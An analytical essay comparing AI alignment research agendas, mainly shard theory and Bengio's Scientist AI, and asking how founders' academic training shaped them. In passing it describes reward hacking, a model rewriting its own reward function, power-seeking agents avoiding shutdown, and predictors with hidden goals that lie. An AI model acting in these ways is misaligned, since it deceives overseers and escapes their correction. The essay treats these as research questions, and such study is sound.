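The founding text has a departure score of 1. It gets the point for replacing the ideal agent with an ideal estimator, which has no aims and takes no actions. It doesn't discuss utility functions, so it counts as keeping them. It still expresses uncertainty as probabilities, but revises them using heuristic arguments instead of Bayes' rule. A reader who thinks this replaces the probability distribution could score it 2. The theory covers a finished network but not how training produced it, and it came years before ARC's experiments.

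The score is the same however one classifies Christiano, but the match with his training is not:

| Christiano's background | Matching ancestors | What the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | Circuits and proof verification | A theorist may find it natural to define the problem before experimenting |
| MIRI's circle | None, because it isn't an academic field | He stayed about as close to MIRI as Garrabrant and Kosoy did |
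| Machine learning | At most a minor one | Experience with large models didn't lead him to put experiments first |

The match between the agenda and Christiano's training in theoretical computer science is sound but incomplete, because the agenda's central rule comes from number theory. Number theory would match his first degree, which the coding ignores. If his doctorate was in statistical learning theory, the match is weaker still, because that field studies what one can infer from samples, and heuristic arguments are meant to work without them. Neyman and Xu can't be counted as further matches, because Neyman completed his doctorate after 2022 and Xu's training is unconfirmed.

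Christiano and colleagues want to apply the theory to machine learning, but they drew little from that field in developing it. Their clearest borrowing is the plan to keep a set of test problems private, so that nobody can design an estimator around the answers.

Christiano's case also weakens the idea that founders diverged from MIRI simply because they wrote after large networks became available. He had led a team working on such networks, and his founding text appeared in the same year as Byrnes's, which scored 4. His theoretical training and his earlier work with MIRI could each explain why he began with definitions, and their effects can't be separated by looking at his career.

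## Two agendas from machine learning: shard theory and Scientist AI

Shard theory and Scientist AI owe more to machine learning than heuristic arguments do, because both start from how people train neural networks. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope began shard theory in 2022 to explain how rewards shape the goals of a person or a machine. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that would explain the world without having goals. Bengio thinks training a system with rewards tends to make it pursue reward, and Turner disagrees.

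### Turner, Pope and LessWrong

Turner studied computer science at Grinnell College in Iowa and has a doctorate in the subject from Oregon State University, according to River Cities' Reader. He finished it in 2022, shortly before the founding text appeared in September. Pope was still a doctoral student at the same university when the text appeared, so the coding relies on Turner's doctorate. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* gives Pope's field as computer science, and AXRP (2023) introduced him as applying language-processing methods to biological data.

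Turner came to alignment through the rationalist forums. He recalls in *Swimming Upstream* that he had just finished Yudkowsky's Sequences when he saw an opening for a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. He then changed his doctoral programme to work on AI safety, despite pressure from his university, and found a new adviser. He also worked through the textbooks in MIRI's research guide.

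In spring 2022, Pope told Turner that he had a new way to think about alignment. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short route to a solution, and decided this was enough to risk looking silly. With Charles Foster and Logan Smith, they set out the theory in a series of essays on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, collected as *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022).

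### How a reward becomes a drive

Pope had asked why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves, that is, stimulate their own reward circuits directly. Evolution could hardly have prepared people to resist that temptation, since wireheading became possible only recently. He and Turner looked for the answer in how people learn during their lives.

They assume that most of the brain's decision-making circuits start out close to random, that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input, and that rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them. The first assumption resembles Byrnes's learning-from-scratch hypothesis, and Turner likewise concludes that genes can't attach a reaction, such as fear, directly to a learned concept, such as death.

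The founding essay, "The Shard Theory of Human Values" (2022), takes a baby as its main example. The taste of juice triggers a reward, and the baby's brain strengthens the computations that seem to have led to it, such as the impulse to grab a juice pouch within reach. Later rewards strengthen turning towards a pouch, and eventually making plans to find one. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. The essay also gives a social example, in which a friend's smile triggers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

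Several shards can be active at once, and each one pushes for or against a plan. Suppose a child can either drink juice or play with a friend. When the juice pouch is in sight, the juice shard has a strength of 5 and the friendship shard a strength of 3, so the child drinks. When the pouch is in a cupboard, the juice shard's strength falls to 1, so the child plays. Both options were available each time, so a utility function that scored only drinking and playing would have to rank drinking both above and below playing.

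One can always make a utility function fit behaviour by counting the situation as part of the outcome. Turner acknowledged this in an interview with AXRP (2021), where he said that people trivially maximise a function that gives 1 to whatever actually happens and 0 to everything else. Such a function is useless for prediction, so shard theory's claim is that a list of drives and the situations that trigger them describes a trained system better than a utility function does.

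This might not remain true of a very capable system. Pope and Turner expect shards to bargain with one another, and Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that committee members who can make contracts will end up acting as a single utility maximiser. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, shard theory might describe only a temporary stage in a system's development.

### From human values to AI

Pope told AXRP that the best way to give an AI human values is to reproduce, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph records the colours more accurately than a second painter could, but it leaves out the brushwork and the smell of the paint. If nobody knows which features matter, repeating the original process is more likely to preserve them. He thinks brains and language models learn similarly enough for this to work, because both learn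 mostly by prediction and then adjust to a smaller number of rewards.

Filan asked why researchers shouldn't look for a method to align an AI with any goal they chose. Pope doubted that one exists. He is sceptical of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, because people arrived at it by introspection before they had seen deep learning work. MIRI took the danger of arbitrary goals much more seriously in its 2014 agenda.

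One objection to the founding essay was that political attitudes are partly heritable, so genes must influence values somehow. Turner agreed, but suggested that genes do this by adjusting how parts of the brain learn or how neurons first connect, just as someone can inherit a talent for mathematics without inheriting any theorems. This keeps the theory consistent with the evidence but makes the theory harder to test, since almost any inherited tendency could have such a cause.

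Another complaint was that most of the theory's true claims were already familiar from work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a system for predicting sensory input, and that new terms hid the resemblance. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it doesn't address top-down influences that could make values less dependent on particular situations. A sympathetic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether the number changes. Answering would require a mathematical definition of a shard, which the founding essay doesn't give.

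### Why reward might not be the goal

The series also includes "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", in which Turner criticises the idea that a system trained with rewards will want reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner wrote that he had believed this despite doing his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

He begins with what the training algorithm does. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's choices directly, a reward makes the action before it more likely. For a choice between two actions, one version of the rule is

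new log-odds = old log-odds + α × reward × (1 − p)

Here p is the current probability of the rewarded action, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a robot either picks up a piece of trash or ignores it, each with a probability of 50%, and α is 2. If it picks up the trash and gets a reward of 1, the probability of doing so again rises to 73%. After a second reward, it rises to 82%. The reward affects the size of the change, but the robot needs no concept of reward for this to work.

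The rest of the argument is about what the robot learns to want:

1. When the robot gets its early rewards, it is processing information about trash, such as where it is and how to grip it.
2. Training strengthens these computations, so the robot develops drives that concern trash.
3. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand that a person gives the rewards by pressing a button, and that it could press the button itself.
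4. It judges this plan by the drives it already has. Pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and weaken its interest in trash, and so lead to less trash getting picked up.
5. It therefore leaves the button alone, much as people who care about their families avoid a drug that would make them stop caring.

Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who want other things. If a robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. The second argument relies on theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that those theorems require the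 system to explore all its options, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

He concludes that a trained system will probably not value reward above everything else, and that people shouldn't treat a reward function as a statement of what they want the system to achieve. Developers who accept the second conclusion would stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and instead ask which computations each reward will strengthen.

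### Planning, pretraining and pizza

The argument works best for systems that act without much planning. Some algorithms plan explicitly by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, including AlphaZero, which learned board games by combining a neural network with search. Byrnes's model of the brain also involves planning, with a critic that estimates the reward a plan would bring.

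Turner replied that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn which actions to take without modelling their consequences. He expects similar conclusions for many systems that plan, and thinks the key question is how much of a system's thinking while it acts consists of search. The restriction to model-free methods is substantial, because a highly capable system would probably plan a good deal. But a planner with a learned critic chooses actions using the critic's estimates, which could come to track finished tasks as easily as reward, so the objection doesn't show that the textbook view is right.

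Turner has since conceded a different point, that the third step assumes a system learns about reward only after it has formed other drives. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning starts, so rewards could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He said in 2025 that he hadn't understood this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

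Turner still expects ordinary training not to produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake, which he distinguishes from what developers usually call reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model finds an unintended way to do well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. A reward optimiser would interfere with the reward itself, even if the task remained undone. When Anthropic tried to lead a model by gradual steps into rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials. This supports Turner's view only weakly, because a system can also act for the sake of reward without tampering with it, and researchers have no reliable way to tell this motive from others.

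Even the human evidence is mixed. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He notes that pleasure may not be the brain's reward signal, and that he doesn't know how the two are related.

### The maze experiment

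Turner's group got its first experimental results in 2023 from a network that guides a simulated mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it the year before, rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

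Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, published their analysis as *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has about 3.5 million parameters. In a layer roughly halfway through it, they found 11 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, that were active where the cheese was. They then put a large value at another position in one of these channels while the network ran, without retraining it. The mouse often went to that position, although there was no cheese there.

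They also ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and used the difference between the two sets of activations:

new activations = activations − (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

After this subtraction, the mouse largely ignored the cheese and was more likely to continue to the corner. The researchers could therefore weaken one tendency and leave the other in place. According to the MATS page *Alex Turner*, the project introduced steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Turner and his collaborators later applied the method to the language models GPT-2-XL and Llama 2.

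The control was only partial, and the mouse was easier to redirect to squares near its usual route to the corner than to squares far from it. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that several parts of it represent the same goal.

Shard theory predicts this result, but so do other theories. The cheese and the corner were almost in the same place during training, so the rewards didn't distinguish between them, and that alone could lead a network to approach both. The experiment also examined a finished network, while shard theory is mainly about how drives form. To test that, researchers would need to vary the rewards and predict which drives appear. The experiment doesn't bear much on "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" either, because a network this small shows no sign of having a concept of reward to pursue or ignore.

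### The ancestors and score of shard theory

Shard theory takes from reinforcement learning the idea that rewards strengthen the computations that preceded them. Turner's doctorate was on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, so this idea closely matches his training. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, which David Udell wrote in a programme that Wentworth supervised, describes the agenda as applying modern machine learning to the question of how systems acquire values.

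Shard theory's picture of the brain comes from neuroscience, which neither founder had studied for a degree. Much of it reached them through Byrnes. Turner said that shard theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes's account and from private conversations with him, and that Byrnes knew far more neuroscience than Turner did. Turner thought the two accounts differed in emphasis, because he and Pope pay more attention to how drives bargain and how people come to reflect on their own values.

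The founding essay has a departure score of 4, with the same breakdown as Byrnes's: one point for replacing the ideal agent with human beings and other trained learners, one for replacing the utility function with shards, and two for making the learning process the centre of the theory. It keeps probability by default, since it describes a brain that predicts its surroundings and proposes no other account of belief. It also keeps the commitment to putting theory first, because Pope and Turner reasoned from everyday examples and other people's research, and the maze experiment came later. A reader who thinks they prioritised evidence from real minds over theory could score it 5.

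### Turner's earlier work on ideal agents

Turner is a useful test of how much a founder's academic training explains their agenda, because he had recently worked on the kind of agent that shard theory rejects. He wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli, his doctoral adviser. The paper formalizes an argument from MIRI's 2014 agenda that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

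The agent in the paper knows its environment perfectly and always follows the policy with the highest expected reward. Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to obtain reward from there, for many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the total reward an ideal agent can collect from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards.

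For example, an agent might choose between shutting down permanently and entering a hallway that leads to three rooms, where it can pick one and stay forever. Each of the four final states gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is the average of one such reward, 0.5, while the power of the hallway is the average of the highest of three, 0.75. If the agent is patient enough that the time in the hallway doesn't matter, shutting down is the best choice for only one in four reward functions, because each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

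The general proof relies on symmetry. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the shutdown reward with that of any of the three rooms gives a function that makes that room best. Functions that favour staying on therefore outnumber those that favour shutdown. The theorem doesn't require knowing the agent's goal, but it depends on how one counts reward functions.

The paper would score 0 under this comparison's coding rules because it studies an ideal agent, describes the agent's aims as a function to maximise, keeps probability, leaves out training, and consists of proofs. A year later, Turner helped write a text that scores 4, though he was still in the same field and had been at the same university until that summer.

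He later wrote that the paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the optimisation target "super strongly", and added a disclaimer to it. In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, he dropped the requirement that the agent choose optimally. Similar results hold for many kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing some setting, such as a reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. He still likes the theorems, but he was reluctant to publicise the sequel because he thought it would encourage people to worry about utility maximisation in the wrong way. Writing from outside the field, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) how much such results can contribute to the case that AI will disempower humanity.

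The change was less sudden than the two scores suggest. By September 2021, Turner was telling AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the behaviour people want from an advanced AI, and that it wasn't a very good description of human goals. Part of his reason was that the power-seeking theorems suggest very few objectives are safe to maximise. The gap between the scores also comes partly from comparing a narrow paper with a broad essay. His doctorate in reinforcement learning was compatible with both positions. He attributes the change to Pope's questions and to his own decision to stop choosing familiar problems that produced neat theorems.

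### Bengio's route to alignment

Bengio received his doctorate in computer science from McGill University in 1991, for work on neural networks that recognise sequences such as speech. He became a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, a large academic institute for machine learning. He turned to AI safety from academia in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and had no early connection to MIRI or LessWrong.

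Bengio set out his agenda with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the main danger comes from building systems that have goals and can act on them, partly because a capable agent trained to maximise reward could take control of the reward mechanism and then try to stop people from taking it back. Turner has criticised Bengio for treating this as following from the definition of reinforcement learning. If Turner is right, this route to catastrophe is less likely than Bengio thinks, but a system could still acquire dangerous goals unrelated to reward.

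### A system that explains

Bengio and colleagues want to build a system with no goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. One part produces possible explanations of the data, and the other uses those explanations to answer questions. Current language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people rate highly. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did, perhaps because it was true, because they were mistaken, or because they were lying. This contrast is close to Christiano's distinction between a reporter that translates what an AI knows and one that predicts what a person would believe.

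The system doesn't commit itself to a single explanation. It averages over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data)

T stands for an explanation, and P(T | data) is its probability given the data, calculated by Bayes' rule. Suppose another AI proposes an action, and Scientist AI has two explanations of how the world works. The first has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm. The second has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance. A system that relied only on the more probable explanation would report a risk of 0.1%. Weighting each explanation's risk by its probability gives about 5.1%, so Scientist AI would block the action if people had set a limit of 1%.

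One main use that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI is as a guardrail around agents that people can't otherwise trust. They also hope it will speed up scientific research and help researchers find out whether safe agents are possible.

### The debt to generative flow networks

The obstacle is that nobody can list every possible explanation of a large body of data. Bengio's answer draws on generative flow networks, which he developed with colleagues in 2021, originally to propose new molecules. Such a network builds an object step by step, and training makes the probability of each finished object proportional to its score:

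P(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′)

A generative flow network produces objects in proportion to their scores. If three objects have scores of 6, 3 and 1, it produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a system that maximised the score would always produce the first. The name comes from a comparison with water in pipes. If the first two objects share an opening step, 90% of the water flows through that step and then divides two to one between them.

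To apply this to explanations, one scores each explanation by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the data. This score is the numerator in Bayes' rule, and dividing it by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior probability. A perfectly trained network would therefore produce each explanation with its posterior probability, without computing the sum that usually makes Bayesian inference impractical.

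### Can a predictor turn into an agent?

A system that only makes predictions can still affect what happens. Suppose a bank would probably survive if nobody predicted its failure, but a public warning would make customers withdraw their money. A published forecast of a 2% risk of failure could prove accurate, and so could one of 95%. Since either could score well, a system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts may learn to favor those that make the world easier to predict.

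Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by keeping the system's training separate from the effects of its answers, and by asking it about hypothetical situations in which those answers have no influence. The question would then be how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast, which has a single right answer. People will still react to what they read, but the system won't have chosen its answer to produce that reaction. However, it can't directly give customers a forecast of what will happen once they have read it.

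A deeper worry is that training could produce a predictor with hidden goals, which answers honestly until lying would serve them. Demski and Garrabrant described the general form of this danger in "Embedded Agency". Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has only one best solution, the true Bayesian probabilities, so a perfectly trained system can't choose answers to serve its own goals. More computing power should also bring the system closer to those probabilities, whereas it may make an agent better at exploiting flaws in its reward.

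This would be a strong reply if anyone could train the system perfectly. A real network only approximates the right probabilities, and a hidden goal needs to affect only a few important answers. The guarantee also assumes that the network can express a good explanation of the world, an assumption that Kosoy and Appel rejected. As one precaution, Bengio and colleagues studied a guardrail in 2024 that uses the more pessimistic of the plausible explanations instead of the average. This approach has something in common with infra-Bayesian worst-case reasoning.

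Users could also turn the system into an agent themselves by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. They would be using Scientist AI's competence to pursue their own goals. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk, but no training objective can remove it. Addressing it requires limits on who can use the system and for what.

### LawZero

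Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit based in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It grew out of Mila and started with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its name refers to Isaac Asimov's zeroth law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm humanity. In January 2026, LawZero announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

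Bengio made LawZero a nonprofit because he thinks commercial pressure pushes companies towards agents. That pressure is also a problem for LawZero, because most customers value an agent that can do a job more than a system that can only assess how the job might go wrong. Scientist AI is therefore more likely to spread as a guardrail for other companies' agents than as a replacement for them.

### The ancestors and score of Scientist AI

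Scientist AI uses Bayesian inference to define a correct answer and generative flow networks to approximate it. Bayesian inference belongs mainly to statistics, although machine learning researchers use it widely. Generative flow networks clearly belong to machine learning, which fits Bengio's doctorate in computer science. But he and his colleagues invented them 30 years after he earned that doctorate, so they show that he built on his own recent research and are weak evidence of what he learned as a student.

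The founding text has a departure score of 4. It gets one point for its object of study, because it replaces the ideal agent with an ideal predictor, as Christiano did with his estimator. It gets two for dropping the utility function, since Bengio and colleagues don't want the system to have any aims. The last point is for training. They choose an objective and describe what a network that satisfied it perfectly would do, but not how training would change the network. The agenda keeps the commitment to probability more firmly than any of the others, and its founders set out the theory before anyone had built the system.

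### Different routes to the same score

| Commitment | Shard theory | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| The object of study is an idealised agent | 1 | 1 |
| A utility function describes its aims | 1 | 2 |
| A probability distribution describes its beliefs | 0 | 0 |
| The theorist can set training aside | 2 | 1 |
| Theory comes before experiment | 0 | 0 |
| Departure score | 4 | 4 |

Turner and Bengio both abandon the utility function. Turner thinks it describes trained systems badly and wants to shape the drives they develop instead. Bengio, who thinks systems with strong goals are all too likely, wants to build one with no goals.

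The two agendas also treat training differently. In shard theory, the order of rewards matters because early rewards create the drives that determine how the system responds to later rewards. Scientist AI is supposed to reach the same probabilities whatever path training takes, so Bengio can reason about the end point, much as MIRI reasoned about ideal agents. Pope and Turner's agenda therefore has more in common with the agenda of Byrnes, a physicist, than with Bengio's.

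Both founding texts present a theory and leave the tests for later, though much machine learning research starts with experiments. The founders' background in machine learning plausibly explains the attention both texts pay to the signal that trains a network. It doesn't explain why Turner and Bengio disagree about reward, since Turner held a view close to Bengio's when he finished his theorems and gave it up within about a year.

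## Evidence from outside the nine agendas

Nine agendas are too few to show how much a founder's training matters in general. Alignment researchers have debated which disciplines to recruit from, mostly drawing on personal experience. Sociologists and economists have used far more data to study scientists who leave their field, but their studies don't cover alignment.

### Wentworth's case for physicists

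In December 2024, Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work on easy problems and avoid the ones that matter most. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that led to Christiano's agenda. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer, and gets small but tangible results. Funders can see those results much more easily than they can tell whether the results make anyone safer, so Bob stays in the field.

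Wentworth thinks many people also look at the hard part of a problem, see nowhere to start, and return to something easier without quite noticing. In his experience physicists are the main exception, because once they understand the hard part they tend to see a way to approach it. He had in mind the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

He blames the shortage of such people on student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs had become the main way into the field, and he says they attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He thinks the work requires roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, gives less general skill. He would also keep the new physicists in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

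When a reader doubted that alignment needed that kind of intelligence, Wentworth replied that he was thinking mostly of the applied mathematics physicists know. He said people usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought self-study could in principle supply most of the knowledge. If he is right, founders will borrow from whatever outside fields they have studied, and training in physics matters less, since anyone who has read widely enough should do as well as a physicist.

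His evidence has the same weakness that he finds in the rest of the field. A physicist who looked at alignment, made no progress and went back to physics would not have been at ILIAD. Without knowing how many did that, one can't tell whether physicists are unusually good at finding ways to make progress on alignment or he met only those who had found one.

### The reply that recruiters had already tried

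One organiser of AI safety training in France answered that recruiters had more or less tested the idea and that it hadn't worked. The organiser's first example was Scott Aaronson, who spent a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI (interviewed in Filan, 2023). He worked on the theoretical foundations of AI safety and on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that people can later identify its source. The organiser thought that Aaronson had mostly applied techniques he already knew and that the results had not helped much.

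Aaronson's case is weak evidence about whether to recruit physicists, because he is a professor of computer science. His earlier field was quantum complexity theory, the study of which problems quantum computers could solve efficiently, and his training is closer to Christiano's than to Riechers's. Even if the organiser is right about the value of Aaronson's work, his is only one case.

In the other example, the organiser held a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building systems that accept correction, and sought out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. In the long run, the people who succeeded in the field were instead those who already cared about the problem, had read Yudkowsky's Sequences and were willing to publish their work online.

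This is some evidence that community ties matter more than raw ability, but it doesn't directly contradict Wentworth, who had asked for people with years of technical study. The organiser admitted that the students might have been too young, and someone else familiar with the French groups added that the groups hadn't tried to recruit doctoral students. The organiser was also judging people by whether they went on to do useful work of any kind, and thought that policy and risk management had done more good than alignment theory, so a person could fail that test and still found a theoretical agenda.

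### Disagreements about the field itself

A later reviewer of Wentworth's LessWrong post said he was wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of the people MATS trains. Neither the reviewer nor Wentworth gave figures, so their exchange doesn't settle what trainees have studied.

The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth called avoidance was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. On this reading, the post mainly expresses Wentworth's own taste for physics-like theory. That would be a problem for his evidence as well as his tone, because if he recognises progress partly by its resemblance to physics, he will find that physicists make more progress, regardless of what they contribute to safety.

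Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to organise ILIAD and had persuaded Riechers and approached Murfet, did not fully agree with Wentworth. He was flattered by the praise for the conference, and he considers mathematical research on alignment important and neglected, but he called blanket dismissals of other work silly. The work he valued included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler parts, and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which he thought probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays do. He worried that contempt for mainstream research was hardening in parts of the rationalist community.

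He also shared a comment from Shai, who said that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that their approach works better, preferably in a concrete experiment. Shai thought it was easy to be taken in by beautiful ideas, and that critics could settle into being outsiders who never make real progress.

This is an argument against Wentworth's separate community, and it comes from two people who helped bring physics and geometry into alignment. Both computational mechanics and singular learning theory needed someone who knew the mathematics and someone who could connect it to neural networks. A community made up mostly of physicists would have fewer people who could make that connection.

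### What physicists bring with them

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) recruits for physics-based research as part of its strategy. Its *Introducing PIRAMID* announces a research division that uses statistical physics to study what happens inside neural networks. Dmitry Vaintrob leads a team on learning theory, Andrew Mack leads a team building tools for examining networks, and Ari Brill leads a team making artificial data with a known structure. The theory should predict what a network will learn, the tools should find it, and the artificial data should show whether both are right. PrincInt compares this to how physicists divide their work between theory, experiment and phenomenology, which connects the two.

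PrincInt had hired a group of affiliated researchers over the previous year and a half, and several of them now help lead the division. It has also run workshops and started to support new academic groups. The announcement includes no figures for how many physicists took part, how many stayed or what they published. ILIAD doesn't appear to have published such figures either. Even good figures from PrincInt would be weak evidence about whether training determines a founder's choice of ideas, because PrincInt set up the division to use physics and hired its researchers to do that.

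Lauren Greenspan, who was writing a series with Vaintrob on applying quantum field theory to AI, is enthusiastic about physics but more careful than Wentworth about the culture that comes with it. *Is AI Physical?* (Greenspan, 2025) describes physics as a scientific culture with its own standards, habits and historical baggage. Physicists like a single theory to cover very different systems. For example, the Ising model, a grid of simple interacting units, describes both magnetism and the phase transition of water. They also expect a new theory to reduce to the old one wherever the old one works, as general relativity reduces to Newton's gravity.

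Physicists are used to connecting the behaviour of many small parts to the behaviour of the whole, and to making do with rough estimates. These habits could help with AI, where researchers can predict how a model's overall performance improves with size, data and computing power, but don't know which of these regularities are universal or why particular abilities appear at particular scales.

But Greenspan also says that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, for instance by treating everything as a bell curve, and that data from the web may be too messy for such simplifications. She suspects that some of their intuitions succeed in physics only because an established body of physics supports them. In a field without that support, judging all research by the standards of one discipline could shut out better ideas too early.

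Her account suggests looking for the influence of a physics degree in more than borrowed theorems. A founder might use no physics and still prefer simple, general explanations. But mathematicians and economists often prefer them too, so this preference would be much harder to trace to a physics degree than a named theorem is.

### What happens when scientists leave their field

Studies of scientists who change fields seem at first to reach opposite conclusions about whether outsiders do well, partly because they measure different things. An idea can be new without being useful, and neither quality shows where it came from. Finite factored sets, for example, introduced new mathematics and took their central question from Pearl's work on causality, but nobody has yet used them to make an AI system safer.

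For *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) analysed tens of millions of papers and patents in the life sciences, physics and technology. They modelled which keywords tend to appear together, and which cited journals do, and called a publication surprising if its combination was unlikely under the model. Surprising work was more likely to be among the most cited 10%. It arose most often when scientists from one field published a solution for readers in a distant field, and less often from individuals or teams with mixed backgrounds.

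This supports Wentworth's hope for outsiders but not his advice to study as widely as possible, because the surprises came mainly from specialists who took their knowledge to a new field. Riechers and Murfet fit that description better than Wentworth does. The study is observational, though, so it doesn't show that sending specialists into distant fields would produce more breakthroughs. It also counts only published work, so it leaves out specialists whose ideas failed before publication.

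Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) followed researchers as they changed topic, in *The pivot penalty in research*, which appeared in *Nature*. They measured each move by comparing the journals that a researcher's new paper cites with those that the researcher's earlier papers cited:

pivot = 1 − cos(old, new)

"Old" and "new" list the share of references that go to each journal, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. If a physicist has only ever cited one physics journal, a new paper that splits its references equally between that journal and a machine learning journal has a pivot of about 0.29, and one that cites only the machine learning journal has a pivot of 1.

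Across millions of papers and patents, larger pivots were associated with lower impact. Hill and colleagues defined a hit as a paper among the most cited 5% in its field and year. For papers from 2020, about 7% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty had grown over five decades, and it also affected researchers who moved into work on COVID-19, whose reason for moving came from outside their own research. But these are averages, and citations are an imperfect measure of success, especially for work whose value may take decades to become clear.

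The two studies can be reconciled because a surprising combination of fields doesn't require a large pivot. A scientist who applies familiar methods to a new problem will still cite much of the old literature, so the pivot may be modest. Riechers did this when he applied computational mechanics to transformers. Leaving the old literature behind is a large pivot, and a scientist who does so may have no advantage over the specialists already in the new field. Byrnes did something closer to this when he took up neuroscience. Work like Riechers's would probably do better on average by the usual academic measures, but those measures don't show whose theory is right. Many founding texts in alignment are also forum posts, which citation databases cover poorly.

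Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) measured success more directly in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*. Companies posted 166 scientific problems on InnoCentive, a website that offered prizes for solutions, and more than 12,000 scientists took part. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win the further a problem lay from their field.

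Solvers chose which problems to attempt, so a chemist who entered a biology contest had probably already seen a promising connection. The comparison is useful because founders also choose their problems. But the companies could state what they needed and recognise a solution. Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is, as the argument over Wentworth's post shows, and nobody can yet test a solution on the systems that worry them most. The contests therefore show that outsiders can solve a well-defined problem, but founding a field of research is a different task.

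### How psychology got its founders

In *Social Factors in the Origins of a New Science*, Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966) asked why experimental psychology became a lasting discipline in nineteenth-century Germany, although people elsewhere had similar ideas. They attributed this to academic career prospects. German physiology had high prestige but few openings for professors, while philosophy had more openings but less scientific standing. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and worked in physiology, took a chair in philosophy, then applied the experimental methods of physiology to philosophers' questions about the mind.

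Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridisation. Someone who moves to a new post but wants to keep the standing of the old one has a reason to bring the old methods along. Of the four studies, theirs offers the clearest prediction about outside ancestors. Founders who had established themselves in a field before entering alignment should borrow from it, and people who entered as students or amateurs should have less reason to.

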